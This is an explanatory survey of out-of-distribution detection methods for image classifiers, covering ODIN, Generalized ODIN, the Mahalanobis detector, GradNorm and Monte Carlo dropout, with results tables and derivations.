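Liang and colleagues compared gradient norms on one of their CIFAR-10 networks at $T=1000$. CIFAR-10 images had larger norms than most of the outliers, even among images with equal softmax scores. The comparison at equal scores matters more, because a norm that only rose with the score would not improve the ranking. They connect the result with adversarial examples, which show that small changes to familiar images can greatly alter a classifier's scores. The argument also assumes that the step is small. When $\varepsilon$ is too large, the first-order approximation fails, and detection got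 worse in their tests.

Jevnisek and Avidan tried to train networks to satisfy the assumption. They added a term to the training loss that compares the gradient for the correct class with the gradients for the other classes, then applied ODIN to the resulting network. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and ten sets of outliers, the average FPR95 fell on all three of their architectures, including from 35.3% to 27.6% on the largest. With CIFAR-100, it fell on two architectures and rose on the third, from 55.8% to 60.1%. The added term had a weight of only one millionth, so it is unclear how much of these changes came from the gradients rather than ordinary variation between training runs.

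### The original experiments

Liang and colleagues trained two main kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: a DenseNet, whose layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers, and a Wide ResNet, whose layers have more channels than usual and shortcuts between them. On CIFAR-10, the DenseNet mislabelled 4.8% of test images and the Wide ResNet 3.7%.

The outliers were photographs of objects from TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, and photographs of scenes from two collections called LSUN and iSUN. To match the 32 × 32 format of the CIFAR images, the researchers either cut a small patch from each photograph or shrank the whole picture. They used 1,000 outliers from each set to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ for that set and tested on the rest. The table gives FPR95, first for the plain softmax score and then for ODIN:

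| Outliers | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% → 4.3% | 38.9% → 23.4% | 67.8% → 17.3% | 66.6% → 43.9% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.8% → 7.5% | 45.6% → 25.5% | 82.2% → 44.3% | 79.2% → 55.9% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% → 8.7% | 35.0% → 21.8% | 69.4% → 17.6% | 74.0% → 39.6% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6% → 3.8% | 35.0% → 17.6% | 83.3% → 44.0% | 82.2% → 56.5% |
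| iSUN, shrunk | 37.2% → 6.3% | 40.6% → 21.3% | 84.8% → 49.5% | 82.7% → 57.3% |

In the first and best-known result, the softmax score accepted 347 of every 1,000 cropped TinyImageNet pictures and ODIN accepted 43. ODIN improved on the softmax score in every case, but by less on the Wide ResNet, even though it was the more accurate classifier.

On the Wide ResNet, ODIN also improved FPR95 much more than the other metrics. For shrunk TinyImageNet pictures against CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell by 20 points, but AUROC rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%, and AUPR with CIFAR-10 as the positive class fell from 89.7% to 89.0%. Liang and colleagues had chosen the settings to minimise FPR95, which depends heavily on the lowest-scoring familiar images. ODIN seems to have raised the scores of those images without improving the rest of the ranking much.

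Random noise gave the most dramatic improvement. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, ODIN cut the FPR95 for Gaussian noise from 95.4% to 0.2%.

Liang and colleagues also tested near outliers. They split the classes of CIFAR-100 at random, trained on 80 and used the other 20 as outliers, so the outliers came from the same collection as the training data and differed only in class.

| Network trained on 80 CIFAR-100 classes | Softmax FPR95 | ODIN FPR95 |
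|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 84.1% | 81.1% |
| Wide ResNet | 80.4% | 78.3% |

On the same DenseNet, the softmax score accepted a similar share of shrunk TinyImageNet images, 84.4%, but here ODIN cut that share to 46.3%. So the share of outliers that softmax accepted did not predict how much ODIN would help.

The distance between the outliers and the training images, each taken as a group, was a better predictor. Liang and colleagues measured it with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of images within each set with the similarity between the sets. Like the one-class SVM, this measure uses a Gaussian kernel. The discrepancy was 0.057 for the 20 held-out classes, about 0.1 for the shrunk pictures and about 0.4 for the cropped ones. ODIN's FPR95 on the DenseNet fell as the discrepancy rose.

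The TinyImageNet and scene pictures differ from CIFAR images in source and preparation as well as in class. Some of ODIN's large gains may therefore come from detecting a change in appearance. Yang and colleagues found that many detectors are sensitive to such changes. The CIFAR-100 split removes most of the change in appearance, and most of the gain also disappears.

Liang and colleagues describe a case that remains hard for ODIN. The network had learned "apple" but not "red pepper", and it produced very similar logits for a picture of each. In both cases the second and third logits were close to the top one. Neither temperature scaling nor input perturbation can do much to separate two inputs when the classifier responds to them in nearly the same way.

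The ODIN paper also reports that, with the threshold set to accept 80% of familiar images, the CIFAR-10 DenseNet correctly labelled up to 98.5% of the accepted familiar images but only about 82% of the rejected ones. Sending rejected images to a person is therefore somewhat useful even when they are false alarms, because the classifier mislabels them more often.

### Temperature and pixel step apart

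Liang and colleagues chose settings for one set of outliers and also tested them on the others. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and cropped LSUN scenes as the outliers, the best setting was $T=1000$ with no input perturbation. The middle column below uses this setting, so it shows the effect of temperature alone on the DenseNet. The last column adds a perturbation of 0.0014. A few figures differ from the main results by up to a point.

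| Outliers | Softmax | $T=1000$ only | $T=1000$ with pixel step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN, shrunk | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

Temperature scaling accounts for most of the reduction from 34.7% to 4.3%. The pixel step roughly halved the remaining misses on the three shrunk sets, but raised them from 8.1% to 13.8% on the cropped scenes, where the assumption about gradients evidently failed. Salehi and colleagues likewise conclude that temperature scaling generally helps more than the pixel step.

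Noise is an exception. For Gaussian noise against CIFAR-100 on the DenseNet, the chosen temperature was 1, so the pixel step alone produced the fall to 0.2%. The chosen temperature was also 1 for the 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes, and the step was only 0.0002, so ODIN barely differed from the softmax score. A high temperature did not help there, presumably because unfamiliar classes from the same dataset, like the red pepper, have much the same pattern of gaps as the familiar ones.

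### Doubts about the gradients

Whether familiar inputs have larger gradients depends partly on the temperature. Differentiating the log-score gives

$$
\nabla_x\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)=\frac1T\sum_{i\ne\hat y}S_i(x;T)\,\nabla_x\bigl(f_{\hat y}(x)-f_i(x)\bigr)
$$

At $T=1$, when an input has a confidence of 99%, the other classes share the remaining 1%, so the weights in this sum add up to 0.01 and the gradient is usually tiny. Familiar inputs tend to have high confidence, so they can easily have smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones. At $T=1000$, each weight is about $1/N$ regardless of the confidence.

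Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, found a similar reversal. They worked at $T=1$ and took gradients with respect to the weights of the network's last layer, whereas ODIN takes them with respect to the pixels. When they differentiated the loss for the predicted class, familiar ImageNet images had smaller gradients than outliers, which they expected because training minimises that loss. When they differentiated a measure of how far the prediction was from equal probabilities on all classes, the familiar images had larger gradients. They use the size of this second gradient directly as a detection score.

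In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) reverse ODIN's perturbation. They adjust the pixels to lower the score, repeat this several times and keep the lowest score. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial examples, confidence fell more for outliers than for familiar images. Chen and colleagues argue that raising the score, as ODIN does, gives false confidence to outliers that resemble the training data, while familiar images gain little because their scores are already near the maximum.

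To first order, a step up raises the log-score by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$ and a step down lowers it by the same amount, so the two methods rely on opposite assumptions about which inputs have the larger gradients. The difference in temperature explains some of the disagreement, since the basic version of the downward step uses the ordinary softmax. It may not explain all of it, because a version with temperature scaling also beat the plain softmax score, even on a network with ordinary training. Adversarial training also favors the downward step, because it explicitly rewards a network for keeping its confidence on familiar images when the pixels change.

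Input perturbation has also failed to help on larger images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) added it to another detector for an ImageNet classifier. Average FPR95 rose by 4.6 points to 41.8%, and perturbation of any size made detection worse on three of the four sets of outliers. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) suggests more broadly that detectors that use gradients may owe their performance to information that simpler calculations could also supply.

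ODIN's original settings are still in use. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) runs ODIN with temperature $T=1000$ and perturbation size $\varepsilon=0.0014$, the values Liang and colleagues chose for most of their outliers on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet. For other networks and data, they chose perturbation sizes from zero to 0.0038, using sample outliers to guide each choice. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) keeps the input perturbation but chooses its size without outliers.

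## Tuning ODIN without seeing the outliers

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on 1,000 images from each outlier set. They tried all 210 combinations of 10 temperatures, from 1 to 1,000, and 21 step sizes, from 0 to 0.004, and kept the one with the lowest FPR95. None of the tuning images were used for testing, but they showed the same kind of outlier as the test images. A hospital that wants to catch unexpected scans has no such sample. If it did, it could train an ordinary classifier to tell expected scans from unexpected ones.

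Liang and colleagues replied in advance that the choice of tuning outliers appears to be unimportant. They tuned on each of seven outlier sets in turn and tested on all seven. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, six of the seven led to the same settings, and only the cropped scenes led to a different choice. On the Wide ResNet the choices varied more. The table gives FPR95 for that network:

| Test outliers | Softmax | ODIN tuned on the same set | ODIN with the worst other tuning set |
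|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% | 27.1% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 45.6% | 25.5% | 32.9% |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.0% | 21.8% | 31.3% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 35.0% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| iSUN, shrunk | 40.6% | 21.3% | 28.9% |

Tuning on the wrong set made ODIN's results 4 to 10 points worse, but ODIN still beat the softmax score every time. Tuning on random noise, which anyone can generate, came within about 3 points of the best result on every set except the cropped scenes. These results are fair support for the reply, but all seven sets consist of noise or photographs from other collections. The experiment left out near outliers, such as the 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes, for which the best settings were a temperature of 1 and a step size near zero.

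### Tuning on one kind of outlier and testing on another

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets: one for the in-distribution images, one for the outliers used in tuning, and one for the outliers used in the final test. They ran each detector on 308 such combinations and measured accuracy on an equal mix of in-distribution images and outliers, so guessing scores 50%. As a check, they included an ordinary binary classifier trained to separate the in-distribution images from the tuning outliers. It learned to do this almost perfectly within a few epochs but did much worse when the outliers came from the third dataset.

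ODIN did better than the other detectors on the larger images, but it averaged below 80% accuracy on them. This is well short of the near-perfect figures in the original paper, though the results are hard to compare because Shafaei and colleagues used larger and more varied images and also fitted the threshold to the tuning outliers. Some of the errors may therefore come from a badly placed threshold rather than a poor temperature or step size.

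A test on skin images separates the two kinds of shift more cleanly. Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, trained a classifier on close-up images of skin lesions and left out two diseases. Those diseases served as one kind of outlier, and photographs from phones and ordinary cameras served as the other. They tuned ODIN on each kind and tested it on the other:

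| Tuned on | Tested on | Softmax AUROC | ODIN AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two diseases | Other cameras | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| Other cameras | Dermatofibroma | 80.9% | 72.3% |
| Other cameras | Vascular lesions | 73.2% | 65.3% |

The choice of tuning outliers mattered a great deal here, and a clinic would have done better without ODIN. Kim and colleagues suspect that the pixel step blurred the features that distinguish one disease from another. Tuning on the diseases themselves gave a temperature of 10 and no step, while tuning on the other cameras gave a temperature of 5 and a small step, so the step is the more likely cause.

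Training on outliers carries a similar risk. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to make low-confidence predictions on images of house numbers. The share of house numbers it detected rose from 13.7% to 99.8%, but the share of TinyImageNet photographs it detected fell from 13.6% to 9.9%.

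Some users skip the tuning and copy the published values. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (Sergin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looks for unknown defects in images of hot-rolled steel. It uses $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.0012$ because the ODIN paper suggests them. This requires no outliers, but the values come from experiments on tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, and there is no particular reason to expect them to suit steel.

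### Choosing the step from familiar images

Hsu, Shen and colleagues tried to remove the outliers from the tuning altogether in *Generalized ODIN*. They fix the temperature at 1,000, since higher values change little. For the step, they take a set $V$ of in-distribution images held back from training and choose the size that raises their total score the most:

$$
\varepsilon^*=\arg\max_{\varepsilon}\sum_{x\in V}S(\tilde x_\varepsilon)
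$$

Here $\tilde x_\varepsilon$ is the image after a step of size $\varepsilon$. The search covers only six sizes, from 0.0025 to 0.08, and requires no image labels. It yields a single step size for all outliers.

The argument for this rule is that the step raises the scores of familiar images more than those of outliers, so a step that raises familiar scores a lot should also separate the two groups. But the rule does not measure how much the outliers' scores rise. To first order, the log-score rises in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so the total peaks only where this approximation breaks down on familiar images. The rule therefore picks the step beyond which the total score of familiar images stops rising, which may not be the step that best separates them from outliers.

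Hsu and colleagues compared their version of ODIN with one tuned on each outlier set. The table shows their results converted to FPR95. The last column is for their other proposal, a classifier with split logits.

| Training data | Outliers | Softmax | ODIN, tuned on outliers | ODIN, tuned without | Split logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 52.6% | 7.6% | 48.1% | 4.2% |
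| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunk | 43.7% | 3.8% | 40.8% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 59.5% | 13.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 77.7% | 57.4% | 40.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, shrunk | 76.3% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.1% | 29.4% | 64.7% | 23.0% |

Without access to the outliers, ODIN lost most of its advantage over softmax on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough, because the tuned figures come from an earlier paper, which used separately trained networks of the same type. The tuned version did worse on two of the CIFAR-100 rows. Extra information should not make results worse, so the networks must have differed. The untuned results on the CIFAR-10 photographs also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 16 to 18 points.

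Untuned ODIN can do worse than softmax. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 63.9%, compared with 87.7% for softmax. One possible reason is that the smallest step in the search, 0.0025, is larger than the 0.0014 that Liang and colleagues chose for most of their CIFAR-10 tests. This comparison assumes that both teams measured pixels on the same scale.

### Splitting the logit

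The split-logit classifier starts from a fact about conditional probability. A softmax classifier estimates the probability of each class on the assumption that the input is in-distribution, which is a ratio:

$$
p(y\mid \text{in},x)=\frac{p(y,\text{in}\mid x)}{p(\text{in}\mid x)}
$$

Suppose an outlier has a probability of 0.1 of being in-distribution and 0.09 of being an in-distribution dog. The classifier's confidence in "dog" is the ratio 0.09/0.1, or 90%, even though both probabilities are low, so the numerator, 0.09, would be a better score.

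Hsu and colleagues therefore build each logit as a ratio too:

$$
f_i(x)=\frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}
$$

The divisor $g(x)$ is a single number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its last-layer features. In the recommended version, $h_i(x)$ is the cosine of the angle between those features and a learned vector for class $i$. Training uses the ordinary classification loss. After training, the detector discards $g$ and uses the largest $h_i$ as its score.

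For example, one image might have cosines of 0.8 and 0.2 with $g=0.1$, and another might have cosines of 0.4 and 0.1 with $g=0.05$. Both have logits of 8 and 2, so their softmax scores are identical, but their new scores are 0.8 and 0.4. The divisor $g$ acts as a temperature that the network learns to set for each input.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing forces $h$ and $g$ to behave like the two probabilities, because training includes no outliers. Their measurements also cast doubt on that interpretation. If $g$ estimated the probability that an input is in-distribution, it should work as a detector by itself. It reached an AUROC of 85% to 93% on six sets of real images when the training data was CIFAR-10, but only 36% to 54%, roughly chance or worse, when it was CIFAR-100.

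The largest $h_i$ nevertheless works well. Averaging their ResNet-34 results over eight outlier sets, two of them noise, shows how much each change contributed to AUROC:

| Classifier and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logits, softmax score | 89.3% | 72.5% |
| Cosines without a divisor | 75.4% | 57.0% |
| Dot products with a divisor | 97.0% | 72.3% |
| Cosines with a divisor | 97.9% | 94.2% |
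| Cosines with a divisor, plus pixel step | 97.8% | 96.2% |

On CIFAR-100, the cosine and the divisor helped only when used together. The pixel step added two points there and nothing on CIFAR-10, so almost all of the gain over softmax came from the new classifier. Unlike ODIN, that classifier requires retraining, and it lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.5% to 75.8%.

The gains also depend on the kind of shift. Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 173 kinds of object from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes in several styles. For photographs of new classes, untuned ODIN and the split logits both did worse than the softmax score, with AUROCs of about 70% against 75.1%. For sketches of the known classes, both did better, with 80.7% for ODIN and 84.5% for the split logits against 75.5% for softmax.

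Techapanurak and Okatani (2019) independently developed a similar combination of cosines and a learned scale in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They report that their method beats existing ones on the three-dataset test of Shafaei and colleagues, using one forward pass and without perturbing the input pixels.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee and colleagues applied ODIN's step to a different score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Their detector measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes. Let $z(x)$ be the features at one layer of a trained classifier, $\mu_i$ the mean of the features for class $i$, and $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

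$$
M(x)=\max_i\ -\bigl(z(x)-\mu_i\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(z(x)-\mu_i\bigr)
$$

This distance accounts for how much the features normally vary in each direction. If they have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another, a point 2 units from the mean has a squared distance of 1 if it lies along the first axis and 16 if it lies along the second. The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. Salehi and colleagues see support for this assumption in the finding that classifying images by the nearest class mean works about as well as softmax, or better.

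Before scoring, the detector moves the image slightly towards the nearest class:

$$
\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x M(x)\bigr)
$$

It then takes a weighted sum of the scores from several layers. The original method sets these weights by regression on a small sample of familiar images and outliers, so the detector learns more about the outliers than ODIN does.

Hsu and colleagues gave every layer the same weight and chose the step size without using outliers. With house numbers as the outliers, the FPR95 rose from 9.2% to 9.4% when the training data was CIFAR-10, and from 17.5% to 56.7% when it was CIFAR-100. On new classes in DomainNet, this version had an AUROC of 53.6%, barely above chance.

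### GradNorm

The detector in which Huang and colleagues use the size of a gradient as the score, without changing the image, is called GradNorm. The quantity they differentiate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between equal probabilities on all $N$ classes and the classifier's probabilities $p_i$:

$$
D(x)=-\log N-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i(x)
$$

The derivative of $D$ with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i-1/N$. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last-layer features $z_k$, so the derivative with respect to the weight that connects feature $k$ to class $i$ is $(p_i-1/N)\,z_k$. Adding up the absolute values over all these weights gives

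$$
\text{score}(x)=\Bigl(\sum_i\bigl|p_i-\tfrac1N\bigr|\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_k|z_k|\Bigr)
$$

The score is therefore high when the prediction is decisive and the features are strong. Huang and colleagues found that it works better than the divergence alone, which leaves out feature strength. With this formula, the detector can calculate the size of the last layer's gradient from a single forward pass.

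*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) argues that it is still unclear why outliers should have smaller gradients. The formula partly explains this, since either weak features or an uncertain prediction is enough to make the gradient small. Whether a given outlier has either property is an empirical question.

### What the pixel step costs

ODIN takes roughly three times as long as the softmax score because it adds a backward pass to the pixels and a second forward pass, and the backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Storing the first forward pass's intermediate results for the backward pass takes extra memory, and some software for running networks on small devices cannot compute gradients.

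Leaving out the perturbation step avoids all of this and, in the original DenseNet experiments on CIFAR-10, would have kept most of ODIN's gain on photographs. The step is also the riskier part of ODIN when there are no outliers to set its size. A designer who has only familiar data would do better to start with temperature scaling alone.

Among the 2025 detectors related to ODIN, LogitGap avoids the extra computation because it has no pixel step. The reversed step of Chen and colleagues adds another forward and backward pass each time it is repeated.

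## Monte Carlo dropout as an uncertainty score

ODIN and the softmax score both use one fixed set of trained weights, but the training data seldom determine those weights completely. Two networks may therefore label every training image correctly and still make different predictions on an unfamiliar one. Monte Carlo dropout estimates this variation with a single network by running it repeatedly with different units switched off.

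### Dropout in training

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting. Whenever a training example passes through the network, dropout switches off each hidden unit with probability 0.5. A unit then cannot rely on particular other units being present, so it has to learn a feature that helps in many combinations. On the MNIST digits, the best published result for a standard network was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropout combined with a limit on the size of each unit's incoming weights reduced this to about 130, and randomly dropping 20% of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110.

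Dropout multiplies the output $h_j$ of unit $j$ by a mask $m_j$, which is 1 with probability $r$ and 0 otherwise. A layer of 100 units has $2^{100}$ possible combinations of mask values. Each combination gives a different thinned network, and all these networks share the same weights.

For prediction, Hinton and colleagues switched all the units back on and halved their outgoing weights, because twice as many units were active as during training. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) describe this in *Dropout* as an easy approximation to averaging the predictions of all the thinned networks.

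Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from two hidden units, 2 from the first and 1 from the second. With $r=0.5$, the four masks are equally likely and give outputs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their mean is 1.5, and halving the weights gives the same value in a single pass. But the four outputs have a variance of 1.25, which the single pass does not show. To measure this spread, Gal and Ghahramani proposed keeping dropout on after training.

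### From masks to a distribution over weights

Their justification comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the weights $\omega$ as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. A prior $p(\omega)$ describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data $D$ to give the posterior, $p(\omega\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\omega)\,p(\omega)$. The prediction for a new input $x$ then averages over all weights, in proportion to their posterior probability:

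$$
p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\omega)\,p(\omega\mid D)\,d\omega
$$

With few relevant training examples, many different weights remain plausible and their predictions can differ widely. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$, adjusted to be as close to it as possible. Gal and Ghahramani argue that ordinary dropout training already does this.

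The dropout masks define $q$. A random mask $m$ turns a learned weight matrix $W$ into $\hat W=W\,\mathrm{diag}(m)$, which leaves each column of $W$ unchanged or sets it to zero. Each pass with a fresh mask therefore uses one random draw from $q$, and adjusting $q$ means adjusting the learned matrices.

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Substituting Bayes' rule into its definition gives

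$$
\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega\mid D)\bigr)=-\int q(\omega)\log p(D\mid\omega)\,d\omega+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr)+\log p(D)
$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so it does not affect training. The first term is small when random draws from $q$ fit the data well, and the second is small when $q$ stays close to the prior.

The first term is a sum over the $N$ training examples. Dropout training estimates it using one random mask for each example, and this estimate is correct on average. If we assume that a network predicts a number and that the observed value is the network's output plus Gaussian noise with precision $\beta$ (variance $1/\beta$), then example $n$ contributes a constant plus $\frac{\beta}{2}\bigl(y_n-f(x_n;\hat\omega_n)\bigr)^2$, which is a multiple of the ordinary squared error.

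The second term becomes weight decay. The prior on each weight is Gaussian with variance $1/l^2$, so a large $l$ favours small weights and smooth functions. Each column keeps its learned values with probability $r$ and is otherwise zero, so the average of $-\log p(\omega)$ under $q$ is $\frac{r l^2}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ plus a constant. The rest of the divergence hardly depends on $W$ when the network has many hidden units. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani also add a tiny fixed amount of Gaussian noise to each weight under $q$, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite.

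Adding the two terms and dividing by $\beta N$ gives

$$
\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac12\bigl(y_n-f(x_n;\hat\omega_n)\bigr)^2+\frac{r l^2}{2\beta N}\sum_i\lVert W_i\rVert^2
$$

This is the ordinary dropout loss (leaving out the bias terms), with weight decay $\lambda=r l^2/(2\beta N)$. Solving for the precision gives

$$
\beta=\frac{r\,l^2}{2N\lambda}
$$

For example, with $r=0.5$, $l=1$, 10,000 training examples and $\lambda=10^{-5}$, the precision is 2.5 and the noise variance is 0.4. Doubling either the weight decay or the amount of data, with the other fixed, doubles the implied noise variance. More data should reduce the influence of the prior, so keeping $\lambda$ fixed makes sense only if each example is noisier. The same argument applies to classifiers, with the softmax loss and $\beta=1$.

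The 2016 paper states the result for deep Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, derive it directly for neural networks, including convolutional ones. The full argument requires dropout before every layer of weights. Many networks use dropout only near the output, which amounts to treating the earlier weights as known. Critics dispute whether the masks give a good posterior, but a designer can still compute the spread and test how well it works as a score.

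### The mean and variance of repeated passes

To make a prediction, the method runs the input through the network $R$ times with fresh masks, which gives outputs $f_1,\dots,f_R$. The estimated mean and variance of the prediction are

$$
\bar f=\frac1R\sum_{t=1}^{R}f_t,\qquad
\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\frac1\beta+\frac1R\sum_{t=1}^{R}f_t^2-\bar f^2
$$

If five passes give 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, the mean is 2.0 and the variance of the passes is 0.08. With a precision of 2.5, the total variance is 0.48.

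Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data does not remove it. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of a fair coin, for which the best possible prediction is always 50% heads. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which weights are right, and more data can reduce it. In the variance formula, $1/\beta$ is the aleatoric part and the spread of the passes is the epistemic part. Since $1/\beta$ is the same for every input, it does not affect the ranking, so a detector can use the spread alone.

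### Four scores for a classifier

In pass $t$, the classifier gives each class $c$ a probability $p_t(c)$, and $\bar p(c)$ is the average of $p_t(c)$ over the passes. Four scores are common, and all are higher for more uncertain inputs, so the detector accepts an input if its score is at or below the threshold.

Predictive entropy measures how evenly the average prediction spreads over the classes:

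$$
H=-\sum_c\bar p(c)\log_2\bar p(c)
$$

Predictive entropy ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to the logarithm of the number of classes (*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, 2020). With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1 bit for two classes and about 3.3 bits for ten. Some papers use natural logarithms instead. For example, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022) gives the two-class maximum as 0.693.

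Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes:

$$
I=H-\frac1R\sum_{t=1}^{R}\Bigl(-\sum_c p_t(c)\log_2 p_t(c)\Bigr)
$$

The subtracted term estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder, the mutual information, estimates epistemic uncertainty. Smith and Gal interpret mutual information as how much we would learn about the weights from the input's true label. If every plausible set of weights gives the same prediction, the label provides no evidence for one set over another, so the mutual information is zero.

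The variation ratio measures how often a pass's label differs from the most common one. In one version, the detector samples a label from each pass's class probabilities and takes the share of samples that differ from the most frequent label. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) instead counts the passes whose highest-probability class differs from the overall prediction. The fourth score is the variance of the class probabilities across passes, averaged over the classes.

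The table compares these scores for four inputs to a dog-and-cat classifier. Each pair lists the probability of "dog" first. The variation ratio shown is the version with random draws, in the limit of many passes.

| Input | Passes | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variation ratio | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
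| C | half (0.9, 0.1), half (0.6, 0.4) | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| D | all (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Inputs A and B have the same average prediction, (0.5, 0.5), so both have an entropy of 1 bit. For A, every pass also has an entropy of 1 bit, and subtracting this leaves a mutual information of 0. For B, each pass assigns a probability of 1 to one class and has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A threshold of 0.5 bits on mutual information would reject only B, while the same threshold on entropy would reject A, B and C.

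Rejecting A may be a false alarm. Smith and Gal point out that a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 can have high entropy and low mutual information even though it resembles the training data. But an outlier can also produce (0.5, 0.5) in every pass, and mutual information would then miss it. Entropy suits an operator who wants to set aside every doubtful label, while mutual information is closer to what an outlier detector needs, as long as outliers make the passes differ.

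None of the four scores detects an outlier that behaves like D. Mutual information can never exceed entropy, so switching from entropy to mutual information does not help when the network is confidently wrong in every pass.

The two versions of the variation ratio can also disagree. If every pass gives (0.51, 0.49), drawing a class at random from each pass produces a ratio of 0.49, while taking the most probable class produces 0 because that class is always "dog". The version with random draws behaves more like entropy, and the other more like mutual information.

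Variance has the weakest theoretical basis of the four, but Smith and Gal show that it approximates mutual information. Replacing $\log p$ with $p-1$, the first term of its Taylor series around $p=1$, turns the formula for mutual information (in natural logarithms) into the variance summed over the classes. For B this sum is 0.5, while the exact mutual information is 0.693. The approximation is rough, but the two scores will often rank inputs similarly.

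### The original experiments

Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on a picture of the digit 1, which they rotated in steps to make 12 images. They ran each image 100 times through LeNet, an early convolutional network, trained on MNIST with dropout before its last layer. The predicted label was 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the last five.

For the upright digit, the logits for "1" were well above those for the other classes in every pass. For the images classified as 5, the ranges of the leading logits overlapped, and the softmax probabilities varied from nearly 0 to nearly 1. One pass could therefore give "5" a high probability and another almost none. Gal and Ghahramani suggest asking a person to label such an image.

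They also tested predictions far from the data, using about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the record, then had them predict well beyond its end. None of the networks continued the seasonal cycle. At one distant point, the standard network with rescaled weights predicted 0, the average of the centred data, with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout left on, the average prediction was no better, but the predictions varied widely from pass to pass.

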